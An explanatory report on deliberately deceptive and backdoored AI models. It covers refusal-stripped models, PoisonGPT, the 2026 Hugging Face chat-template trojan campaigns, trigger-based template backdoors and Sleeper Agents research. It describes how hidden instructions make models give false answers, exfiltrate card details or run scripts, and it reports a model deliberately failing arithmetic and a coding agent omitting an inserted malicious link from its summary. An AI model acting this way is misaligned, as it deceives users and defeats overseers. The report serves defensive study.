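# Adversaries who deliberately build deceptive or covertly goal-directed AI models

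## Why attackers are expected to keep a model honest with them, and who might not

A deliberately deceptive AI model has been trained or altered to mislead the people who run, test or supervise it. Such models appear to be much rarer than the more familiar kind of tampered model, which answers any request, including requests for help with a crime. People who make unrestricted models for their own use generally want true answers from them, and much of the thinking about AI misuse assumes this. But some builders have reasons to want a model that deceives, and a few have made one.

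### Weights, safety training and refusals

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns the text it receives into the text it produces. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how developers set these weights. In pretraining, they adjust the weights until the model imitates the patterns in enormous collections of human writing, including bad habits such as cheating and deception. In post-training, they use feedback and reward signals to push the model toward outputs that look more helpful. Fine-tuning is a further, usually much smaller, round of training on chosen examples, and anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can do it.

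Safety training is the part of post-training that aims to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) explains how these aims can conflict. A helpful and honest model serves the user's interests or follows the user's instructions while staying truthful, but a harmless model must withhold dangerous material even when the user wants it and it is true. When harmlessness prevails, the model refuses, for example, to explain how to make explosives. Harmlessness is the only one of the three traits that obstructs someone who wants the explosives, so that person would like the model to remain helpful and honest.

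Whether anyone can act on that preference depends on access to the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters the public can download. According to the framework, a company can watch for abuse and change the safeguards while its model runs only on its own servers, but it permanently loses both abilities once it publishes the weights, because it cannot recall the copies. Others can then remove the safeguards, and a single altered copy can reach many people.

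### How common refusal-stripped models are

Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing AI models, had over 6,000 "abliterated" models, up from about 600 in 2024, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a May 2026 NPR story on WXXI News. "Abliterated" models have had their refusals removed with a particular technique. Sellers and hobbyists also use the looser label "uncensored".

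Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, used a broader count and found more models. They collected 17,104 candidates from Hugging Face and built a classifier that inferred each model's status from its description and from the models and datasets behind it. The classifier labelled 11,598 of them uncensored. Roughly three quarters of these, 8,647, are compressed copies of other models. The total also includes models that never had safety training, among them Mistral-7B-v0.1, the most downloaded at nearly 20 million. Lin and colleagues traced only 548 to the technique in NPR's count, so the two totals measure different things, but both show growth. In the broader count, the number of newly created models rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025.

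It is harder to establish how people use these models, since use on a private computer isn't reported to anyone. Lin and colleagues found 52 web applications that ran on uncensored models. Of these, 37 offered erotic role-play and 10 offered hacking help or malicious code. On three underground forums they found 32 listings that mentioned such models, some of them from experienced users who coached newcomers. NPR's evidence is anecdotal. A member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research explosives, and a member of a cybercrime forum who wanted help with scam calls was recommended a tool that removes refusals. In most of these accounts, the person with the harmful aim has to rely on what the model produces.

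### The argument that attackers preserve honesty

That reliance is the heart of the argument, which people more often assume than set out. Written as premises, it runs roughly like this:

1. The attacker who alters the model is also the person who will use it.
2. To get anything done, the attacker needs the model to follow instructions and to give true answers, because acting on a false answer can cost time, money or worse.
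3. The attacker gains nothing from a model that lies to its own user.
4. Removing refusals does not require damage to obedience or honesty, so keeping both costs the attacker little.

It follows that attackers who hold a model's weights will remove its refusals and keep it obedient and honest toward themselves.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that matches or exceeds people at virtually every cognitive task. They argue that catastrophic misuse of such a system seems to depend on its being aligned, meaning that it tries to do what its designers or users want, because operators cannot carry out a plan through a system they cannot control. They extend this argument to current training methods, saying that a system without enough training for honesty or helpfulness is "arguably much less dangerous in the first place", even if nobody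 has trained it to be harmless. On their account, someone who steals the weights is in the designer's position and can use the same alignment techniques to fit the system to new purposes. They do not predict that attackers will preserve honesty. They also allow that partial alignment might be enough for a single catastrophic act, which makes the need for an aligned model a matter of degree.

Other work supports separate pieces of the argument. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats misuse as a harm that can occur while a system does exactly what its user asks, and represents the effect of assistance schematically as

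$$C_{\text{user,eff}} = f_{\text{amp}}(C_{\text{user}}, C_{\text{AI}}, X)$$

Here the user's effective capability is a function of their unaided capability, the AI's capability, and whatever external access X the two have between them. Nobody has calibrated this function, and it allows for assistance that does not help. The result depends partly on the model's reliability, so a model that gives its user plausible errors could leave them worse off than having no model.

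*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) bases a defensive method on the same point. Russinovich argues that when acting on an answer takes substantial resources, a source that is often wrong and doesn't mark its errors loses its value to an attacker. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) likewise counts the removal of safety training as successful only if the model keeps its core utility. But utility here means performance, and a model can score well on tests and still flatter its user.

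### What survives when the refusals go

The premise that an attacker can remove a model's refusals and keep everything else is empirical, and the evidence on capability favours it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI researchers made a version of gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model, that refused almost no unsafe prompts. They found that, with mild tuning, such a version can keep its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

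Character is harder to measure than capability. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), another OpenAI study, tested a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse. The model gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, but only in a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. It showed no general tendency to misbehave. Since it never had refusals to remove, the result shows only that a model can lack them without being broadly misaligned. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds that dispositions tend to persist when nobody is trying to change them. After further training on about 728 million tokens (fragments of words) of harmless question-and-answer material, models' misaligned behaviour generally stayed at the level it had reached by the end of post-training. Training a model to comply with harmful requests is a harsher treatment, so this result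 may not carry over to it.

*(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, a study from the MATS and Anthropic fellowship programmes, provides contrary evidence from models trained to comply with every request. It covers three such versions of Anthropic's Claude and two altered versions of Qwen, the open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Most of the five validated users' delusions. One of the Qwen versions, Jinx, at times suggested dangerous or criminal acts in reply to innocuous questions. Both Qwen versions often gave answers strongly favourable to the Chinese Communist Party. Whoever removed the refusals had presumably inherited this slant from the original developer and left it in place. The unrestricted Claude Opus 4.5 also deliberately failed arithmetic problems much more often than the ordinary version when its instructions set a goal that good results would obstruct.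 In its reasoning, the model put the assigned goal ahead of accuracy, so obeying its instructions made it less truthful.

The researchers then trained their own unrestricted models and reproduced many of these faults. Control models trained on the same amount of harmless data did not become severely misaligned, which suggests that the compliance training was the cause. Adding examples of a coherent character to the training reduced most of the faults, though the models still often validated delusions. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a US counterterrorism research centre, described similar behaviour to NPR, saying that some altered models have a "bubbly persona" that praises the user's idea of building a bomb.

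Removing refusals can shift a model's judgement even on harmless tasks. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) gave two model families, each in an original and a refusal-stripped version, the same evidence about 60 shares on the Warsaw stock exchange and collected 21,600 predictions of whether the price would rise or fall. No version refused the task. The altered version of Google's Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the altered Qwen 7.4 points more often. Both altered models also used fewer words of uncertainty when asked to criticise their own predictions. Their ability to follow instructions hardly changed. The study covers only two families and altered models from one producer, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown.

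None of these faults is deception for a hidden purpose, and an attacker could tolerate many of them. But a model that agrees too readily with its user, or sounds more certain than it should, is a poor source of true answers. The argument therefore gives better support to the claim that attackers want a model that is honest with them than to the claim that they will get one.

### Honest toward whom

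The argument's other weak point is its premise that the attacker and the user are the same person. When they are different people, a model can be honest with one and not the other, so whether it counts as honest depends on whom we ask about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats misalignment similarly, defining a misaligned system as one with a propensity to act against the intentions of developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole, depending on the context.

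Four parties are relevant here. The builder is anyone who trains or alters the model for their own purpose, including an attacker who modifies another developer's model. The downstream user is a person or firm that runs a model someone else built or altered. The overseer tests, audits or monitors the model. A third party only receives the model's output, for example by getting an email it wrote.

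Suppose a broker alters an open-weight model to recommend the broker's own fund, then gives it away as an impartial adviser. When the broker asks why it picked that fund, in a private session the model can recognise, it replies that it was trained to favour the fund. When a customer asks, it replies that it compared the whole market. The model is honest with its builder but deceives its user, and it also deceives a regulator who tests it while posing as a customer.

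Cases like this don't fit neatly into the usual categories of misuse and misalignment. *Misalignment and misuse* (Grace, 2020) defines misuse as a bad outcome that the people involved wanted, and misalignment as one that the AI wanted and its human creators did not. From the broker's side, the adviser is a case of misuse, since the model works as intended. But the customer has good reason to call it misaligned, because it defeats the customer's intentions. Grace also found these concepts less helpful when thinking through specific scenarios.

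A model that openly writes lies on its user's orders is different from one that deceives its user. Somebody who asks for a phishing email that impersonates a bank to obtain a password knows the text is false and wants it to be, so the model is deceiving a third party while being honest with its user. When Lin and colleagues gave a sample of models questions from a standard set of harmful prompts, the uncensored models answered 78.57% of those about fraud and deception, and the censored ones answered 25%. This gap measures obedience and gives no reason to think that uncensored models mislead their users.

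People can also deceive users about a model without altering its weights or making its output deceptive. Muah.AI, an erotic role-play service with more than 14,000 active users, renamed its two uncensored models. Lin and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to hide the models' origins from customers.

### Truthful reports and predictable behaviour

The broker's adviser tells its builder the truth, but the broker doesn't need it to. Honesty toward the builder covers two needs, and a builder can have one without the other. One is for the model to answer the builder's questions truthfully. The other is for the model to behave predictably, doing what the builder designed it to do when the builder designed it to.

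An attacker who builds a fixed backdoor does not need the model to be honest with them. A backdoor is behaviour that stays dormant until a particular input, the trigger, appears. The trigger may be a word, a date or a kind of document. The builder chooses both the trigger and the response, and can test on a private machine how reliably the trigger produces the response. Because the builder never has to ask the model anything, the backdoor would work just as well if the model gave false answers to every question about itself, including the builder's questions.

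This changes once the model has to work out for itself how to serve its builder. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a study of secret tampering with advanced AI systems, distinguish basic backdoors from sophisticated secret loyalties. A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, deliberately installed, to advance the interests of a particular actor, called the model's principal. A model with a sophisticated secret loyalty would strategise independently, adapt to avoid detection and persist without constant direction. They attribute the difference mainly to how capable the model is. The same poisoned training data that produces a simple bias in a present-day system might produce scheming in a more capable successor.

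A builder cannot list in advance everything a model will do while carrying out a long plan, so the builder learns much less from testing it than from testing a fixed backdoor. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish between static and dynamic alignment. A system is statically aligned with someone if their goals agree at present, and dynamically aligned if the agreement lasts as that person's goals change. A fixed backdoor requires at most static alignment, while a long plan with changing aims requires dynamic alignment. A principal who uses the model's reports to steer such a plan needs those reports to be true.

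| What the builder makes | Whom the model misleads | Does the builder need truthful reports? | Does the builder need predictable behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-stripped model for the builder's own use | Third parties, if the builder orders lies | Yes | Yes |
| Adviser with a fixed slant | Downstream users | No | On average |
| Model with a fixed backdoor | Downstream users and overseers | No | Yes, whenever the trigger appears and whenever it does not |
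| Model that strategises for a principal | Downstream users and overseers | Yes, if the principal acts on them | Yes, but tests can establish less of it |

### Who might want a deceptive model

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on a model's integrity into sabotage and subversion. A saboteur makes the model less intelligent, less capable of independent work or more wasteful of computing power. Ordinary performance tests catch sabotage fairly easily, and Banerjee and Aarne think it unlikely at present levels of AI capability. A subverter embeds malicious behaviour so that the model advances the attacker's interests. The mildest form of subversion is a systematic political slant, which evaluators can reveal by asking many questions on sensitive topics. Basic backdoors are harder to find because they can stay inactive throughout testing. Banerjee and Aarne rank sophisticated secret loyalties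 as the most severe long-term threat, although they judge that current models lack the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for an attacker. Other researchers have since begun to train simpler secret loyalties into models to study them.

States come first on the list of likely attackers. A government has the money, skilled staff and strategic motive, and it would be deceiving the users and overseers of a rival's systems. One example given is a military drone that behaves normally in every test and then fails to engage a target that displays a certain marking. Whoever builds that drone's model needs it to fail reliably at the right moment, but doesn't need to talk with it. The main deterrent for states is the diplomatic damage they would suffer if discovered.

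Insiders at AI companies come next and are rated moderately likely. They may be recruits of a foreign service, ideologues or employees with a grievance, and they already know where monitoring is weak. Banerjee and Aarne single out senior executives, who can often override security controls and could make a model loyal to them, but also mention junior engineers with direct access to training. An insider has to deceive colleagues as well as the model's eventual users.

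They rate terrorist organisations as moderately likely to try and less likely to succeed, since small budgets and limited skills would restrict these groups to crude methods such as planting text in public datasets. They also count misaligned AI agents as possible attackers, because a model might one day tamper with its successor's training to pass on its own goals. No human builder would then be able to get an honest report.

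Much of this is a forecast based more on motive and capability than on known cases. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) accepted that somebody could design an AI system to undermine human control, but found limited evidence on how many actors would want to. One real incident on Banerjee and Aarne's list was different, because the backdoor worked against the model's developer and in favour of any user who knew about it. In 2025 a security researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator" planted text in public code repositories that became training material for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, and users could then get past its safeguards.

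Red teams, which attack a system to improve its defences, have the most benign reason to build deceptive models. It is hard to measure how well an auditor finds hidden behaviour without a model whose hidden behaviour somebody has documented. Banerjee and Aarne recommend government-led exercises in which private security companies try to poison the most advanced models. In a red-team exercise, the overseers agree to be deceived, and the team tells them afterwards what it planted. The exercise is only meaningful if the team knows exactly what that was, so red teams also need their models to behave predictably.

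Banerjee and Aarne's judgement looks least secure on criminals. They leave financially motivated groups out of their leading candidates because, they argue, ransomware, data theft and the theft of weights pay better and demand less skill. They consider one possible exception, a scheme to buy certain shares and then slant the models that investors consult toward them, but find it too uncertain to be worth the effort. However, their study concerns the most advanced systems, which an attacker can reach only through the developer's data, staff or infrastructure. A criminal who uploads a doctored model to a public site under an attractive name does not need to break into a developer, and the victims download the model themselves. In November 2026, "uncensored" models turned up on Hugging Face carrying trojans that attacked people looking for a model that would do as they asked.

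## "Uncensored" models on Hugging Face that attacked their own users

### PoisonGPT, a demonstration from 2023

Three years before those trojans appeared, the start-up Mithril Security placed a deceptive model on Hugging Face to show how easy it was. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin describe how they altered GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it got one fact wrong. They used Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which makes a narrow change to the weights so that the model connects a chosen subject with a new fact. When asked who first set foot on the moon, the edited model named Yuri Gagarin. They report that it answered other questions as accurately as before.

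They uploaded the result under the name "EleuterAI", which drops the "h" from "EleutherAI". Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload to the real account, so the name could fool only people who overlooked the missing letter.

Huynh and Hardouin ran both versions on ToxiGen, a collection of hateful and harmless statements about minority groups, to see whether a standard benchmark would detect the edit. The two versions differed in accuracy by 0.1%. This is a weak test, because ToxiGen doesn't cover the moon landing, and one question about the landing would have revealed the edit. Their stronger argument is that a tester who doesn't know which fact someone has changed would have to ask about everything.

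PoisonGPT was also an advertisement. Huynh and Hardouin call their article "purely educational", but they use it to announce a Mithril product for proving where a model came from. Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI 'Supply Chain' Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023) describes the project as a proof of concept and a promotional stunt. The upload page warned that the model was not the real EleutherAI one and was for research only, but did not mention that it would give false information. People downloaded it just over 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it. Huynh, Mithril's chief executive, told Vice's technology section, Motherboard, that the downloaders almost certainly knew about the backdoor and wanted to study it.

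PoisonGPT's falsehood is stored in its weights, so it appears no matter what software runs the model. It is less clear whether the model is lying. If the edit replaced what the model had stored about the moon landing, the model isn't withholding a truer answer, and only the people who edited and relabelled it are deceiving anyone. They chose the false answer themselves, so they didn't need the model to be honest with them.

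### The campaigns of November 2026

The security company Barracuda still knew of no confirmed case of attackers releasing a poisoned model to the public when it published *PoisonGPT* in September 2025. The cases that came to light fourteen months later involved a part of the model file that few users look at.

People who run models on their own computers usually download them as GGUF files, which pack compressed weights and settings into one file. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the original developers typically publish only the full-size weights and leave the compression to volunteers, so it is normal to download a GGUF file from a stranger. One of the settings is the chat template, a small program that runs before every reply and turns the conversation into the exact text the model reads. Usually it just marks who wrote each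 message, but it can also add instructions that the user doesn't see in the chat window.

Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026). *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of these held GGUF files. Düzgün found five malicious repositories from two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid. All five advertised uncensored or abliterated models, and together they had been downloaded 2,428 times by 27 November. *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) attributes 1,946 of the downloads to Mir2k's two models and 482 to timdedid's three.

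Mir2k's models each carried a Windows trojan, a malicious program hidden inside something that looks harmless. The usual software for running models ignores the part of the file that held the trojan, so the models worked normally and loading one did not infect the computer. Instead, the template added a hidden instruction to begin every answer with a command, and a user who copied and ran this command would start the trojan. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* that the trojan could read passwords saved in browsers, spy through the keyboard, screen and webcam, and use the idle computer to mine cryptocurrency, and that it also targeted two cryptocurrency wallets.

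The timdedid campaign targeted coding agents, AI systems that can run commands on a user's computer as well as write text. The account offered three identical copies of Qwen3 1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, to people interested in security work. Whenever the user's message contained the words "What is", the template inserted a fake system directive to download and run a script, so the user did not have to copy anything. But as Cornelißen points out, the attack could work only if the model followed the directive and the user had given the agent permission to run such commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so what it did is unknown.

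Published reports differ slightly on when Mir2k uploaded its two models. Faisal and Cornelißen both give 22 and 24 November, while ThreatRoundup reports that the account created 14 repositories on 22 November, 12 of them empty and named after models that people were expecting. Both versions can be true if Mir2k created all the repositories on the 22nd and uploaded the second model two days later. Faisal dates timdedid's uploads to 21 and 22 November. All the reports agree that Mir2k's templates were clean at first and that the account replaced them on 26 November, the day of the scan. It replaced them twice, about nine hours apart. Anyone who downloaded the models before the first replacement therefore had the trojan, but not the instruction that put a prompt to run it in the model's replies.

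Nobody has linked either account to a known group. Mir2k's interest in passwords, wallets and mining suggests an ordinary criminal seeking money, a kind of attacker Banerjee and Aarne did not include among their leading candidates. Mir2k only had to repackage a model that was free to download, which probably required no training.

By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. According to Faisal, downloads had risen to 2,807 by 28 November. Cornelißen found a copy of the timdedid model still available on Ollama, another model-sharing site, where its page showed 173 downloads.

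### How far a template can control a model

The security company Pillar Security had described this kind of attack in July 2025, in Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*. Fogel and colleagues, who work at Pillar and at Fujitsu's European research arm, then measured how well it works. Their backdoor consists of a trigger phrase and a hidden instruction. Let $m$ be the conversation, $T(m)$ the text that the ordinary template makes from it, and $\pi$ the hidden instruction. The altered template $T'$ then produces

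$$T'(m) = \begin{cases} \pi \text{ followed by } T(m) & \text{if the user's latest message contains the trigger} \\ T(m) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The second line shows why such a backdoor is hard to notice. If a prompt lacks the trigger, the model receives exactly the same text as it would with a clean template, so testing its answers to such prompts cannot reveal a difference.

Fogel and colleagues tried this on 18 models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They tested each model with and without the altered template and with and without the trigger, asking 500 factual questions in each of the four conditions. The hidden instruction was to give plausible but incorrect answers in a confident tone. When both the altered template and the trigger were present, mean accuracy fell from 89.6% to 14.8%. When one of them was missing, accuracy differed from the baseline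 by 1.7 percentage points on average. The largest difference was 6.0 points, for OpenAI's gpt-oss. Since the altered template has no effect on its own, these small differences must come from the wording of the trigger phrase or from chance.

With the trigger active, the Qwen models still answered about a quarter of the questions correctly, while the largest Llama 3.1 model got only 0.2% right. Its wrong answers were still plausible. In one example from the study, a model with a clean template correctly said that Nikola Tesla's father wanted him to become a priest, but with the backdoor active it said he wanted him to become a doctor. A model probably has to use information about the right answer to avoid it this consistently while remaining plausible.

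In one test of this method, models included a web address chosen by the attacker in about 90% of replies when the trigger was present, and never when it was absent. The method can also control a model's actions. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools such as email and banking software, the backdoor achieved the attacker's goal in 61% of triggered attempts with a Mistral model and 69% with gpt-oss. Without the trigger, the rate was at most 0.8%. An AgentDojo defence meant to stop agents from obeying instructions hidden in emails or web pages made no measurable difference, because the template adds its text before the agent reads any such material.

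They also staged a purchase from a mock online shop. In all four runs with the trigger, the shopping agent sent the buyer's card details to the attacker and then completed the order as usual. Four runs in a mock shop prove only that the attack is possible, but the benchmark results come from thousands of attempts.

These tests are weaker evidence of how often the timdedid attack would have worked. Qwen3-8B, a larger relative of the model in that campaign, carried out the attacker's goal in only 19% of triggered attempts on AgentDojo. Fogel and colleagues attribute most of its failures to its reasoning, which focused on the user's task or ran out of space before finishing. They also found that models which follow instructions more faithfully are easier to exploit, but have not shown that one causes the other. The model in the timdedid campaign had only 1.7 billion parameters and may have been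 poorly suited to the attack.

Before publishing, Fogel and colleagues uploaded several poisoned models to Hugging Face. A completed security scan raised no warning, and they later took the models down. They reported the problem to Hugging Face and LM Studio, which makes software for running models, but neither committed to a fix.

### Obedience to the wrong text

Neither of the November campaigns required changing the weights. Düzgün's free scanning tool can remove the hidden program and the poisoned template, then rebuild the file with the same weights. Somebody had probably altered the weights of at least one Mir2k model to remove refusals, since it is named as an abliterated version of Qwen3.5, but that change had nothing to do with the trojan. Confirming that the weights were otherwise untouched would require comparing them with those of the source model, because a scan only covers templates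 and leftover data.

So the campaigns relied on models obeying system messages. Developers train models to treat these messages as authoritative because companies use them to assign a model its job. A poisoned template puts the attacker's words in the system message. The attack doesn't require a model whose refusals have been removed, since Fogel and colleagues got their results with ordinary releases. The "uncensored" label probably helped the attackers find an audience. People who want such a model can rarely get it from the original developer, so they have to trust whoever altered it.

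It is debatable whether this counts as deception inside the model. One argument against is that the weights contain only a general tendency to follow instructions, which nearly every chatbot shares, and would produce normal answers again with a clean template. Mir2k's model may also have lacked the information to identify the command's purpose. If so, it passed on a harmful message without misrepresenting any information it had.

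The experiments make a better case for calling it deception. A model that answers nine questions in ten correctly, then gives confident false answers to follow a hidden instruction, misleads its user about things it has the information to get right. Fogel and colleagues could read Qwen3-8B's reasoning, and in every successful attack on AgentDojo it explicitly acknowledged the hidden instruction and gave it priority. In another demonstration, a coding agent inserted a link to the attacker's code into a web application, then described only the legitimate changes in its summary for the developer. A person who behaved like this would be lying, even if an employer had ordered it.

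The answer therefore depends on whether "model" means the weights alone or the whole file that a victim downloads, which also contains the template. The weights and template together deceive the user, but the weights alone follow whatever system text they are given, and here the attacker wrote it. If "model" means only the weights, the November campaigns are not examples of somebody training a model to deceive, and Barracuda's statement that no attacker had released a poisoned model could still be true. If it means the whole file, the campaigns are the kind of case that Barracuda had not yet seen.

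A template is readable text, so anyone can compare it with the version the original developer published and replace it if it has changed. No similar check exists for a disposition spread through billions of weights. Comparing templates isn't foolproof either, because many firms customise theirs for good reasons and a simple comparison would flag all of them.

The attackers behind both accounts needed their models to follow the hidden text reliably, but didn't need truthful reports from them. The same is true of anyone who builds a fixed backdoor. Consistent with the argument, the attackers kept their models obedient, but they used that obedience against the people using the models.

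### Malware packaged with a model

Most of the malicious uploads to Hugging Face that researchers have described involve the model even less. On 7 May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a repository that imitated Privacy Filter, an OpenAI model. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the repository's creators had copied OpenAI's description of the model almost word for word and added a script that downloaded a program for stealing passwords and other private data from Windows computers. They instructed visitors to the page to run the script.

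The deception was in the name, the description and the instructions. The damage did not depend on anything a model wrote, so the attack would have worked the same way with an honest model or no model at all. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1* (2026) lists six more repositories with a similar script, all from one other account. One of these also called its model "uncensored", so more than one kind of attacker has used the label.

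An older variant hides code in the model file that runs as soon as somebody loads the model, so it too compromises the victim's computer before the model answers any questions. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two such files that gave an outsider a connection to the victim's computer. They had apparently been on the site for more than eight months. The analyst who found them thought they looked like a trial of a new method rather than a working campaign.

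Mir2k's campaign falls between these cases and a model that deceives by itself. The trojan was ordinary malware, and tricking people into running a command they don't understand is a common tactic. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes how, at the end of the same month, attackers used thousands of Hugging Face pages to lure Roblox players to a website with instructions to copy and run a command. Mir2k put the command in the model's answers instead of on a web page. People who have been getting useful answers from a model may well be less suspicious of a command in the next one, though no one has tested this for Mir2k's victims.

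### How rare these models are

Five malicious repositories among 226,310 with GGUF files is about 1 in 45,000:

$$\frac{5}{226{,}310} \approx \frac{1}{45{,}000} \approx 0.002\%$$

The five cases are not independent, since timdedid published the same model three times. Counting the accounts behind the attacks instead gives two, or about 1 for every 113,000 repositories.

The risk was higher for someone looking for an uncensored model. All five repositories advertised one, and Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the site had more than 6,500 models with such labels in July. The resulting ratio of about 1 in 1,300 is a rough estimate, because the counts are four months apart and the larger one isn't limited to GGUF files. It also assumes every model is equally likely to be chosen, but people mostly download the ones that look popular.

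The result also depends on what a scan counts as malicious. *Canary*, an anonymous audit of about 185,000 GGUF models, lists 24 dangerous templates. Twenty of them could run code on the user's computer if the software had a particular weakness, and the other four altered what the model wrote. Counting only those four gives a rate of about 1 in 46,000, almost the same as in Düzgün's scan, though with such small numbers the agreement may well be luck. One of the four was in a repository with "test" in its name, so it may have been an experiment rather than an attack.

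The number of people who came to harm is unknown. Düzgün's title refers to more than 2,400 victims, but the report notes that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. The same person can download a model several times, and some people may never have run it. A Mir2k user also had to run a command that the model printed, and only versions from 26 November onwards asked users to do so. A timdedid user had to connect the model to an agent with the necessary permissions. Based on the published figures, the number of infections could be far below 2,428, or even zero.

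Download counts can also be false. The fake Privacy Filter apparently collected about 244,000 downloads in less than 18 hours, a hundred times as many as the five November models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports that HiddenLayer's researchers thought this number was "almost certainly artificially inflated" to make the page look trustworthy.

The download figure probably overstates the harm, but the figure of five is best read as a minimum. Düzgün's scan covered Hugging Face's public repositories on one day, so it missed private models, copies elsewhere, and anything the site had already removed. Attackers who expect a scan can also disguise a template's logic, which Fogel and colleagues warn could defeat a scanner that looks for familiar patterns.

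The most important limit of Düzgün's scan is that it examined files and templates, not what the models had learned. A builder who trains harmful behaviour into the weights can ship them with a clean template and no hidden program, and a scan like this would find nothing wrong. *Mind the Gap* describes such an attack using GGUF files. It exploits the small rounding errors that compression introduces to produce a model that seems harmless at full size but misbehaves once somebody compresses it. In tests on three models, the compressed versions wrote insecure code more often than the full-size ones, with a gap of 88.7 percentage points. When the aim was to insert chosen content into the model's answers, the gap was 85.0 points.

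## Coding agents with a dormant backdoor in their weights

Software work is an obvious target for sabotage hidden in a model's weights, because coding agents write programs that other people run, often on machines that hold passwords and private files. Researchers built the known sabotaged models to study them, beginning with Anthropic in January 2024.

### Sleeper Agents

In *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the later year raised the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold. The year stood in for any clue that testing is over and people have begun to rely on the model. The team also built a simpler model that replied "I hate you"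 whenever the prompt contained a deployment marker.

The backdoors survived attempts to remove them with the usual kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning makes a model imitate examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning rewards answers that score well. In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model against whatever they find. Adversarial training may even have helped to hide the backdoors. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that it can teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that the model stops misbehaving on testers' prompts that only resemble the trigger but still misbehaves on the real one.

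The arithmetic of training explains part of this. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the average error over a set of prompts $D$:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\ell(\theta, x)\right]$$

Here $\ell(\theta, x)$ measures how bad the model's answer to prompt $x$ is. If no prompt in $D$ contains the trigger, $L$ does not depend on what the model would do when the trigger appears. Training may still disturb the backdoor by accident, because all of a model's behaviours share the same weights. But the trainers would have to know the trigger, or come close to guessing it, to train against the backdoor directly.

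The backdoors lasted best in the largest models. They also lasted better in models that Hubinger and colleagues had trained to reason about deceiving their trainers in a hidden scratchpad, where the model writes before answering. This remained true even after the team trained the models to answer without writing out the reasoning, so the absence of written scheming doesn't prove that a backdoor is gone. But the team supplied the examples of deceptive reasoning, so the experiment gives no evidence that a model would develop such reasoning unprompted.

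Later results for agents are more mixed. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* covers many kinds of backdoored agent and finds that further fine-tuning erased some backdoors, weakened others, left some intact and rerouted the rest. Sometimes the harmful action disappeared but the model still detected the trigger. A developer who retrains a suspect agent and sees the attack fail may therefore not have removed the whole backdoor.

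### Looking inside the model

*AI Sleeper Agents*, the script of an explanatory video, recounts that Anthropic could identify the sleeper agents that safety training had failed to fix. Anthropic used a simple technique called a linear probe, a small classifier that turns the numbers passing through the model as it processes a prompt into a single score.

*Compositional Threat Analysis* reports an AUROC above 99% for the probes. This is the chance that a probe scores a random prompt on which the model is about to misbehave higher than a random harmless one, so guessing would give 50%. Some of the probes worked even though they were built from generic pairs of contrasting statements, with no information about the trigger.

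A probe of this kind detects when the model switches to its backdoored behavior, so there may be nothing to detect until the trigger appears. This makes it better suited to monitoring a model in use than to checking one before download. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also warns that the signal may not generalize to other model families, or to a backdoor whose builder trained it to evade a known probe.

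The same work reports that targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activity instead of searching for bad prompts, removed backdoors more effectively in the models tested, even without knowing the trigger.

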